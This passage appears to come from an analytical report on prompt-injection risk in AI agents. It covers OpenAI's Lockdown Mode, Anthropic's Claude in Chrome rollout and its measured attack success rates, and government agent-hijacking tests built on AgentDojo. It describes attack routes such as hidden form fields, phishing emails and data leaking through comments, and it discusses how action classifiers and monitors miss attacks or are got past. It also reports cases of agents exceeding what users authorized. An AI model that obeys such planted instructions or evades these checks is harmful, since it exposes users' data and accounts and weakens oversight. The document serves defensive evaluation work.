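Between those two launches, on February 13, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off features an attacker could use to steal data. It was first available on ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI intended it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams. On June 4 it began to reach personal accounts and smaller businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reported that free accounts could use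 it too.

Lockdown Mode turns off agent mode and deep research. It limits web browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT can no longer retrieve images from the web, since loading an image sends a request to the server that hosts it, and that request can carry data. The mode also stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and blocks network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

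OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic. The software around the model enforces them in every case, so manipulating the model cannot remove them. OpenAI completely disabled any feature for which it could not give a strong guarantee of this kind.

The setting does little to keep planted text from reaching ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that such text can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and distort the answer. The setting is meant to stop data from leaving, which is the last step of a theft. This is a choice about usefulness as well as security, because an assistant can summarize a document without contacting outside servers, but not without receiving outside text.

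In July 2025 OpenAI disabled ChatGPT agent's memory but let it keep using a live browser. Lockdown Mode disables the live browser instead and leaves memory on. Disabling memory protects only the data stored there, while Lockdown Mode protects any private data that would have left through the routes it closes.

Lockdown Mode may still leave several routes for leaking data. In company workspaces, it does not automatically disable connected apps, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps entirely. Even in a trusted app, OpenAI rates a write action as high risk if an attacker might be able to see the result. For example, the agent could leak data in a comment on a document that outsiders can read, without contacting an unfamiliar server. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it gives the agent more private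 data that an attacker could steal.

Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, which has its own settings. Users of personal accounts can also switch it off for a single chat. They are most likely to do so when a task needs the live web, which removes the protection just when the chat reads new untrusted content. OpenAI warns of further risk from unforeseen combinations of features and undiscovered techniques, and it does not guarantee that theft is impossible.

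### The "Elevated Risk" labels

In the February announcement, OpenAI also introduced a common "Elevated Risk" label for features that users might prefer to leave off. It put the label on a short list of existing capabilities in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, including Codex's internet access. The label comes with an explanation of what the feature changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate to use.

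The label does not block anything. OpenAI argues that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some network-related risks, and that some users will accept those risks and should be able to choose. Its help article on the labels says the labeled features are optional early access, outside the standard warranties for its generally available service. A user who turns one on therefore takes on some of the legal risk as well as the technical risk.

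OpenAI will remove a label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It has not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum attacker effort for this condition, and it does not require an outside tester to agree. The condition at least makes removal depend on better security rather than demand, the reason OpenAI gave for opening Codex's internet access. But outsiders cannot check whether a feature has met it.

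### Fixed restrictions and measured resistance

A developer deciding whether to open a channel can rely on a restriction that makes some harm impossible or on a test in which the model resisted attacks. The case for a restriction is strongest where the model resists attacks poorly. ChatGPT agent failed on a third of the test cases in which it had to fetch private data. If every outgoing route had been blocked, none of those failures could have delivered the data, and neither could attacks that OpenAI had not thought to include. To support the same conclusion by testing alone, OpenAI would have needed a failure rate near zero against attackers who were free to invent new methods.

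A restriction that closes only some of the routes by which data can leave protects much less against an attacker who knows which routes remain open. Suppose the model follows 33% of attacks whichever route they use, and the developer closes two of three routes. An attacker who picks a route at random succeeds in 33% × 1/3 = 11% of attempts, but one who knows which route is open succeeds in 33%, as if the developer had closed nothing. Restricting ChatGPT agent's terminal had the same weakness because the browser stayed on the live web, so it made the terminal safer without establishing whether the whole agent was safe.

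A model's resistance to prompt injection also helps against harms that don't require sending data out, such as false answers and unwanted purchases. This is the best argument for continuing to train and measure that resistance even where a restriction is in place.

A good test result may not hold for a new model, as the drop from Operator o3's scores suggests. A network block works the same way with any model, but it fails when the product around it changes, for example when an administrator enables another app.

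Developers also face pressure to lift restrictions, because restrictions stop people from doing things they want to do. OpenAI restored sign-in to its cloud browser within weeks. Once a restriction is lifted, safety depends on the model's resistance to attacks, the monitors and the user's attention, so it is most useful to measure these while the restriction is still in place. OpenAI did part of this in July 2025, when it tested the model without its surrounding safeguards. The results gave little support for letting the agent access both private data and the open web. OpenAI did so anyway, relying on monitors, confirmations and supervision, though it had not published how these affected injection attacks.

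## Claude in Chrome: from a 1,000-user pilot to general release

OpenAI published how well ChatGPT agent's model resisted prompt injection, but not how much the surrounding safeguards helped. Anthropic published both for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, three times in a year as it opened the agent to more people.

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an agent that sees the user's current page and can click, type, fill out forms and move between pages, using accounts the user is logged in to. Text that a stranger puts on a page or in an email can therefore reach an agent that can act in the user's mailbox or company systems.

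Anthropic designed and ran the tests behind all the success rates it has published for the extension, and it judged the results. Professional red-teamers supplied attacks for the latest test, but Anthropic selected the test environments.

### Access and autonomy, step by step

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the pilot began on August 26, 2025, with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of the company's more expensive plans. Anthropic announced the general release exactly a year later.

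| Date | Who had access | What the agent could newly do | Attack test published with this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read, click and navigate, asking before high-risk actions | 123 cases in 29 scenarios |
| September 16, 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Continue long tasks after the user switches tabs | None |
| September 29, 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | None |
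| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers, in beta | Finish an approved plan without asking again; run scheduled tasks | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment |
| December 18, 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | Take browser tasks from Claude Code and the desktop app | None |
| August 26, 2026 | All paid plans, general release | Act without the user's approval if a classifier clears the action | Attacks by professional red-teamers |

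Anthropic usually widened access and increased the agent's autonomy at the same time. On September 16, it increased the number of users tenfold and let the agent work in a tab the user was no longer watching. On November 24, it opened access to every Max subscriber and added scheduled tasks that could run with nobody at the computer. If Anthropic had then seen more successful attacks, it could not have told from the count alone whether the cause was more targets or weaker supervision.

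The general release changed what Claude could do without a user's approval more than it changed who could use it, since subscribers to every paid plan had been able to use the beta for eight months. Anthropic could have separated the two changes by keeping the old approval rules for the general release and adding automatic approval later.

### The August 2025 pilot

In the pilot described in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, users decided which websites Claude could access, and Claude asked them before high-risk actions such as publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Users could opt in to an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude worked without most of these confirmations. Anthropic had also revised the system prompt to cover sensitive data and actions, blocked Claude from financial, adult and piracy sites, and begun building classifiers to detect suspicious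 instructions and unusual requests for data.

Anthropic ran all its attacks in autonomous mode, so the test measured the model and its automatic safeguards, with no user to notice a problem. The test contained 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email posing as a company security notice led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. With the new safeguards, Claude identified the email as probable phishing and did not delete the messages.

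Across the whole test, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate to 11.2%. Anthropic noted that this was lower than the rate for its older computer-use tool, which also saw the user's screen but had no browser interface. People who had used neither tool, though, were not exposed to these attacks until they installed the extension.

It is unclear what the 11.2% is a percentage of. Thirteen successes in 123 cases would be 10.6% and fourteen would be 11.4%, so Anthropic probably ran at least some cases more than once. It did not publish the number of runs or the share of runs in which Claude read the planted text.

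Anthropic also built a "challenge" set from four types of browser-specific attack, including invisible form fields in a page's code and text in a web address or tab title. The new safeguards reduced the attack success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Because Anthropic had designed safeguards with these attacks in mind, the result is good evidence that it fixed the problems it knew about, but much weaker evidence about attacks hidden in places it had not thought of. Anthropic again did not give the number of cases.

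### An adaptive attacker in November

In November, Anthropic reported results against an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic calculated the success rate only over the attacks each model encountered, so attacks the model never read did not count as failures.

The test compared each model on its own, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with the improved safeguards Anthropic released that day. Each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

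| Model | Model alone | With launch safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In August, the launch safeguards cut the attack success rate by about half. Against the new attacker, they cut it by only 5% for Opus 4.5 and by 22%, their best result, for the two Sonnet models. The improved safeguards cut it by 80% to 86%, depending on the model.

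Anthropic emphasized Opus 4.5 most, its newest and most resistant model, but many people were probably using Haiku 4.5, which had become the extension's default in October. With the improved safeguards, Haiku 4.5 had the highest attack success rate of the four models, at 2.4%.

Anthropic wrote that even a success rate of about 1% "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. It also said the improvements informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers. Anthropic therefore tied the release to published measurements more closely than OpenAI did when it gave Codex internet access. But Anthropic had not announced in advance what rate would be low enough, so outsiders could not tell what result would have delayed the expansion.

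### General release and automatic approval

By the general release, users could choose among three modes, described in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In the manual mode, Claude proposes a plan listing the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In the automatic mode, a classifier reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. In the third mode, "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause for approval and nothing checks its actions automatically.

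The automatic mode is the default in the extension's side panel, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. In August 2025, users had to opt in to let Claude work without regular confirmations, but a year later they had to switch modes if they wanted to approve each plan.

Some limits apply in every mode. Claude must have the user's explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorizations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. The permissions guide also prohibits several actions outright, including purchases, creating accounts and permanent deletions. (The side-panel announcement describes purchases differently, as something Claude may do after asking.)

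The list of prohibited actions also includes following instructions found in emails or web content. No software setting can guarantee that Claude obeys this rule, because Claude has to read the content to do its job, and a successful injection makes it break the rule. At least part of the list therefore depends on the model behaving as intended, unlike the network blocks in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode.

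Anthropic blocked financial sites in August 2025 but relaxed this restriction after the pilot. According to Anthropic's guide *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks for permission before it accesses these sites. The guide strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information.

### How the safeguards work

Claude's training is the innermost safeguard. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding Claude for recognizing them and declining to comply. The attacks come from a library that Anthropic builds from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library to train later models and safeguards.

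A web page reaches Claude as the result of a tool call, such as a request to read the page. The next safeguard, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans that result for signs of an injection. If it finds any, Claude receives the page with a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user.

The probe lowers the attack's success rate among exposed runs, but it doesn't change the exposure rate because Claude still receives the hostile text. It can fail by missing the attack or by issuing a warning that Claude ignores.

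The action classifier checks each action after Claude has chosen it and before it takes place. It compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Suppose a user asks Claude to copy the amounts from some invoices into a spreadsheet, and a planted instruction leads Claude to try to send the invoices to a stranger. Even if the probe missed the attack, the classifier can block the message because the user never asked for one.

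Anthropic developed this mechanism for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier there receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain the attack, and Claude's own explanations because a hijacked agent might use them to persuade the classifier to approve a harmful action.

The Claude Code classifier has two stages. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases those that seem harmless. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of missed attacks, from 1.8% to 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

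The full classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorized, with no attacker involved, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. An attacker might exploit the same weakness by steering Claude towards a harmful action that resembles the user's request.

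Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* states that the extension uses the same mechanism as Claude Code. Anthropic's safety guide mentions at least one difference, which is that the check in the browser can see the latest screenshot. The screenshot helps because a click is hard to judge without knowing what is under the pointer, but a screenshot of a hostile page can also expose the classifier to the attacker's text. The classifier is therefore less isolated in Chrome than in Claude Code, and a red team should test whether text on a page can influence the check.

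When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking for permission at each step. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to keep trying variations until one gets through.

### Why Anthropic retired its first test

By August 2026, none of the attacks in Anthropic's first browser test worked against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. Anthropic considered the test saturated and retired it. Anthropic first developed the test for the pilot and compared its final results with those of November 2025, so the retired version was probably based on the November test rather than the 123 original cases.

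A saturated test can't rank models that all score 0%, and it can't measure a safeguard because there are no successful attacks left to stop. The zero is partly a result of training, since the November attacker used techniques that Anthropic already knew to be effective, and Anthropic trains Claude on known attacks. The attack success rate on such a test will tend to fall as the library of known attacks grows, whether or not a skilled attacker could still invent something new.

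The replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, describes what appears to be the same test. The test has 129 environments that Anthropic keeps out of training, and the attacker makes 10 attempts in each, or 1,290 in total. Claude encounters the attack in a screenshot or when it reads the page, and a program in the environment checks whether the attack achieved its goal.

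Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both had a 0% attack success rate on the retired test, but the new test showed a difference between them. With thinking turned on (the model reasons before it acts), attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5.

### From 1.4% to 16.7% with the same model

Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 on the new test, both alone and with the strongest safeguards that had been available in November 2025.

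| Test of Opus 4.5 | Model alone | With November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 test | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 test | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The attack success rate with safeguards rose about twelvefold mainly because Anthropic replaced the test with a harder one, not because Opus 4.5 had become more vulnerable.

The success rate with safeguards rose twelvefold, partly because attacks on the model alone succeeded 17.6/8.0 = 2.2 times as often, and partly because the safeguards stopped a much smaller share of them. In November, the rate with safeguards was 1.4/8.0 = 17.5% of the rate without them. On the new test it was 16.7/17.6 = 95%, which is 5.4 times as high, and 2.2 × 5.4 gives the twelvefold total. Most of the rise therefore came from the safeguards, which had worked well against familiar techniques but hardly worked against the professionals' attacks.

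The attacks were not the only thing that changed between the two tests, so the calculation is approximate:

- Anthropic could no longer use its November grading model. For the retired test it moved to a more capable grading process with manual review of successful attacks, which produced fewer false positives, and the new test has a program that checks each result. Stricter grading would tend to lower the new rate, so it probably doesn't explain the increase.
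- Anthropic ran the November test without extended thinking and the August 2026 comparison with it. This can matter a lot. On the new test, Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of attempts with thinking and 17.8% without, while for Opus 5 the two rates were close.
- The November figure covers improved classifiers and an improved response to their warnings. Anthropic describes the later configuration only as the strongest safeguards of that time, "running with probes", so the two may not be identical.
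- The November test ran in the browser extension. The system card describes the new test as running in the software of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, which gives the model different instructions and tools.
- Both rates count only attacks that reached the model, but the attacker had 100 attempts per environment in November and 10 in the later test.

As in Rashidi's experiment, some attacks never reach the model, because Claude may finish a task without opening the page that contains them. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.5 encountered fewer of the new attacks than the other models did, although the system card describes environments chosen so that the model would always see the attack. If two models read different attacks, their rates are not quite comparable, even if both are calculated with the same formula.

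The safeguards from August 2025 had already shown the same pattern. They halved the attack success rate on the test published at launch but were far less effective against the next attacker. In both cases, safeguards that people were already relying on performed much worse on the later, harder test. A developer can learn this only by running old safeguards on the new test. Anthropic did so and included the results, which it could easily have left out.

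### Current models with automatic approval

On the new test, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 alone, and none succeeded with both the probes and the action classifier running. (The system card gives 3.70% for the model alone with thinking, apparently from a separate run.) With both safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed the successful attacks by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios.

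The most convincing evidence for the safeguards comes from Mythos 5, which resisted the attacks badly on its own. Anthropic reports that 29.7% of attempts, or about 383 of 1,290, succeeded against the model alone, and that none succeeded with both safeguards on. Only about 48 succeeded against Opus 5 alone, so the safeguards had far fewer to prevent.

The Opus 5 failures were also concentrated in a few environments. If every attempt had an independent 3.7% chance of success, an attacker with 10 attempts would succeed at least once in about 31% of environments (1 − 0.963¹⁰), or 40 of the 129. Attacks actually succeeded in 11, and in those environments more than 40% of attempts worked. A low average can therefore hide a few situations where an attack is quite likely to succeed, and an attacker who finds one has no reason to try the others.

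Resistance did not improve steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic's release post compares Opus 4.5 at 17.6% with Opus 5 at 3.8%, which suggests continuous progress, but Opus 4.8, which came between them, failed in 31.5% of attempts with thinking on the system card's version of the test. With automatic approval, one attack in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, or just under 0.08%. Anthropic's safety guide gives the same figure for its "current configuration" without explaining that the rate depends heavily on the safeguards around the model.

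The Decoder headlined its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but added that the 0% rate holds only in the automatic mode. A user who chooses to skip all approvals loses the action classifier, and Anthropic has not given a rate for Opus 5 with the probes alone. On Opus 4.5, the older probes alone achieved very little.

The action classifier may cope with new attacks better than the earlier safeguards did, because it only has to recognize an action the user did not ask for, whatever the attacker's wording. But Anthropic does not say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing what the classifier blocked. On the day of the general release, Rehberger, who had found the gap in Codex's allowlist, published an attack that got past automatic approval in Claude Code in a small number of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security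 Boundary*.

### Willison's objection and the case for a pilot

On the pilot's first day, Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier, he had predicted that nobody could build a safe browser extension of this kind. He praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but struggled to see how releasing such a tool could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about those risks.

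Anthropic argued that it needed the pilot because internal testing could not reproduce the websites people visit, the requests they make or the attacks they face. It considered the problem urgent because other browser agents were already appearing. Testing with a small group of trusted users would show which protections worked, and Anthropic would widen access as the protections improved. It looked for testers whose setups were not sensitive or critical to safety, and advised them to start with sites they trusted.

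Both positions were reasonable for a pilot of 1,000 people. An 11.2% attack success rate is very bad for anyone who faces a determined attacker. Limiting the number of users does not lower that rate, but it does limit how many people an attack can harm, especially if those people have volunteered and kept their important accounts away from the agent.

Later evidence supports Willison's view of the failure rate. Professional attackers used by Anthropic had a 16.7% success rate against a newer model with better safeguards, so the true rate against skilled attackers in August 2025 may well have been higher than 11.2%. From December, people on every paid plan could install the beta. The latest published figure for Opus 4.5 was then 1.4%, but an attacker as good as those professionals might have succeeded in about one in six attempts that reached the model, unless the user stepped in.

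Willison's doubts about users also look justified. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. If pilot users had caught attacks at the same rate as the testers, their confirmations would have lowered the 11.2% attack success rate only to about 9.7%. This is a rough illustration, because coding commands differ from browser actions. Anthropic responded by making the classifier the default reviewer, conceding much of Willison's point about relying on users.

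His prediction that such an extension could not be built safely has held up less well. Automatic approval stopped every attack in a test where attacks had succeeded against Mythos 5 nearly 30% of the time. It still does not meet his standard of complete reliability, given the 0.3% for Fable 5, and Anthropic tells users that the risk "is not zero". Whether that is safe enough depends on what an attacker could reach in the user's accounts.

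Anthropic made a sound argument for a limited pilot but kept the pilot at 1,000 users for only three weeks. It had written that it wanted to get attack success rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. It then admitted 10,000 people and, two weeks later, the rest of the waitlist, without first publishing another attack success rate. Anthropic may have had better internal results by then.

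The promised benefit of learning from real use is also hard to verify. Anthropic lists real-world monitoring among the sources of its attack library, but does not report in its release posts how many attacks pilot users encountered or which safeguards resulted from them. Professional red-teamers exposed the weakness of the November safeguards, and Anthropic could have hired them before it gave any customer the extension.

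## Government tests of agent hijacking: how attack effort changes the result

Anthropic's change of test raised one model's attack success rate from 1.4% to 16.7%, but the attacks were not the only thing that changed. A government exercise published in January 2025 better isolates the effect of the attacks. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, organized the exercise, and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part. They attacked one model with existing attacks, then with new ones written for it. CAISI calls indirect prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking".

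### AgentDojo, the test bed

The exercise used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich. Each test case combines two tasks (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). The user task is an innocent request, such as counting the day's appointments. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. The agent uses simulated tools to read and change invented data, which contains the attack, for instance in the body of an email.

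The designers recorded which tool calls each user task requires, so they could plant the attack where the agent was likely to read it while doing the task.

AgentDojo has four environments and pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Environment | Simulated tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
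|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The framework has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo reports three scores:

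- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task, without harmful side effects, while the attack is present.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Utility under attack and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose that in 100 cases the agent completes the user's task cleanly in 60 and carries out the attack in 15. Utility under attack is then 60% and the attack success rate is 15%. In the other 25 cases, the agent does neither.

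A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak agent. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues attributed this to weaker models failing at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. In AgentDojo, a tester can check for this by giving the agent the injection task as an ordinary request. Safeguards can also make an agent less useful. One detector cut the attack success rate to 8% by stopping the agent whenever it flagged a possible attack, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

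A short program checks the simulated inbox or bank account after each attack to determine whether it worked. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because a good attack might hijack the judge too. Model judges also make ordinary mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government institutes from several countries in which two model judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

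### From 11% to 81%

CAISI tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. It was then one of the best models on AgentDojo at resisting hijacking, but it is now two years old, so its hijacking rates don't indicate how current models would perform. The comparison is still useful because the model stayed the same while the attackers worked harder.

CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding three new attacker goals: running an unknown program, sending phishing emails and stealing the user's cloud files in bulk. The original AgentDojo could not test the first goal because its agents had no command line, so the staff gave the agent one on a simulated computer. The agent frequently followed the attacker's instructions for all three goals.

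The red team then developed new attacks using a random sample of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on Workspace tasks it had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, Travel and Banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular product.

Testers who stopped at 11% would have underestimated this red team's success rate about sevenfold, and a different team might have exceeded 81%. CAISI doesn't state how many hours or discarded attempts the new attacks took, so the result shows that more effort helped but not how much an attacker needs.

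The new Sonnet also looked much safer than its predecessor when tested with the older attacks, and it probably was safer against them. But CAISI doesn't report testing the new attacks on the predecessor, so it is unclear whether the update made hijacking any harder for a skilled attacker.

Small differences in what the attacker knows can also matter. In an AgentDojo experiment with GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues varied how the planted text addressed the model and its user. Neutral wording succeeded in 45.8% of cases and the correct names in 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut the success rate to about 23%. A fixed attack written for one model may therefore do badly against another because it uses the wrong name, and a real attacker could correct that in seconds.

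### Different harms behind one average

CAISI also measured attack success separately for five injection tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious program, to send a stranger a login code, to send personalized phishing emails, and to steal and delete the user's five largest files and then demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task.

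The average success rate is a poor measure of danger because it gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand. CAISI singled out the malicious program as a disproportionate risk because the attack often worked and could enable many others. Bulk file theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it because the damage would be so great.

Low success rates on long attacks may also depend on the agent's skill. One of AgentDojo's travel attacks required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the scoring program counted every attempt as a failed attack. A more capable agent that was equally willing to obey the planted text would finish more of these attacks, so its attack success rate would rise even though its resistance had not changed.

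### What repeated attempts do

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

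1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts it is about 95%.

The formula fails when the 1% is an average over scenarios with different chances of breaking. Suppose that 1% of scenarios always break and the rest never do. A test with one attempt per scenario again gives a 1% success rate, but 100 attempts per scenario still break only 1% of them. The tester has to repeat attacks on the same scenario to distinguish this case from one in which every scenario has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt.

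With CAISI's figures of *p* = 57% and *k* = 25, the formula predicts success in practically every case, but the actual rate was 80%. The 57% and 80% would both result if, for example, a fifth of cases never broke and the rest broke on 71% of attempts. The average for a single attempt would then be 0.8 × 71% = 57%, and 25 attempts would break nearly all of the vulnerable 80%. The real pattern is probably less neat, but some cases must have been far harder than the average suggests. Opus 5's results in Anthropic's browser test, where attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 environments, also lie between the two extremes.

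How vulnerability is spread across users matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim. If the attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 users, a 1% average success rate produces about 100 successes whether every user is slightly vulnerable or 100 users are completely vulnerable. When the weaknesses are concentrated in a few users, most of the others can withstand repeated attacks, but a single mass mailing does just as much harm.

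Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from them, which can make the formula's estimate too low. UK AISI reports on a 2025 competition in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks and more than 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. When the organizers tried a set of especially effective attacks from the competition on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the target behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. At a constant 3.3% success rate, the formula gives a 29% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts and 97% after 100. The rough agreement may be a coincidence, since the second test used stronger attacks than the typical submission.

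Anthropic's November 2025 attack success rates can understate how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed, because they measure the percentage of individual attempts that worked, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

### Later tests with fixed and adaptive attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) warned that the simple defence of repeating the user's request after each tool result looked reasonable against their attack but would probably fail against one designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this and found the same weakness in eleven other defences. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of the twelve, but attacks adapted to them and backed by ample computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

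Later government tests have moved away from using only public attacks. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on the most secure of three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow planted instructions. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. The ratio could come from rates of 60% and 5% or from rates of 1.2% and 0.1%, which would mean very different things to a developer choosing a model.

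A July 2026 test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is more informative because it used both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes HijackEval, a private test in which attacks arrive through emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI tried 31 public attacks with four malicious goals. For each model, goal and input channel, it used one set of scenarios to choose the strongest attack and another to measure it.

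Using separate sets of scenarios to choose the best attack and to measure it keeps lucky results from inflating its success rate. Suppose all 31 attacks have a true success rate of 5% and a tester tries each on 20 scenarios. If the results are independent, there is about a 91% chance that at least one attack succeeds three or more times, which makes its success rate look at least three times as high as it is. Measuring the winning attack again on new scenarios removes this error.

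None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an automated red-teamer that searched for attacks tailored to each model, and plotted the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of attacks tried. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) but fewer than the closed US models, a gap that its perfect score on the public attacks had not revealed.

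That comparison is limited because the adaptive part of the test covered only one malicious goal and one input channel, with five runs per model. CAISI also tested the closed US models with their developers' surrounding safeguards switched on, but tested the open-weight models without any. The closed models' advantage may therefore come partly from those safeguards.

AgentDojo can still expose weaknesses in models newer than the one CAISI first tested, if the attacker adapts. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker about 10 tries at each of 30 cases. It succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 2025 models that have since been superseded. The Sonnet 4.5 result is based on 12 successes in 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. If the cases were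 equally hard and the tries independent, a 40% rate over 10 tries would correspond to only 5% per try, so a test with a single try might have made the same model look fairly safe.

### A low score before a channel is opened

A fixed test is most useful when the agent does badly. If attacks that anyone can find online still work in a sandboxed copy of the new channel, the developer has good reason to keep the channel closed and doesn't need an expert red team to confirm it. Fixed tests also take little effort to rerun, and repeating the same attacks helps the developer notice when a model update has brought back an old weakness.

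A low score shows only that particular attacks rarely worked in particular scenarios, within the number of attempts the tester allowed. CAISI's 11% success rate was accurate for the attacks it had at the time, but it would have been a mistake to expect the same rate from an attacker prepared to write new ones.

The score also applies only to the channels and actions tested. GLM-5.2's perfect result was for emails, calendar events and documents, so it is not evidence about web pages. The original AgentDojo handled only text, so a low score on it does not show how a browser agent responds to screenshots.

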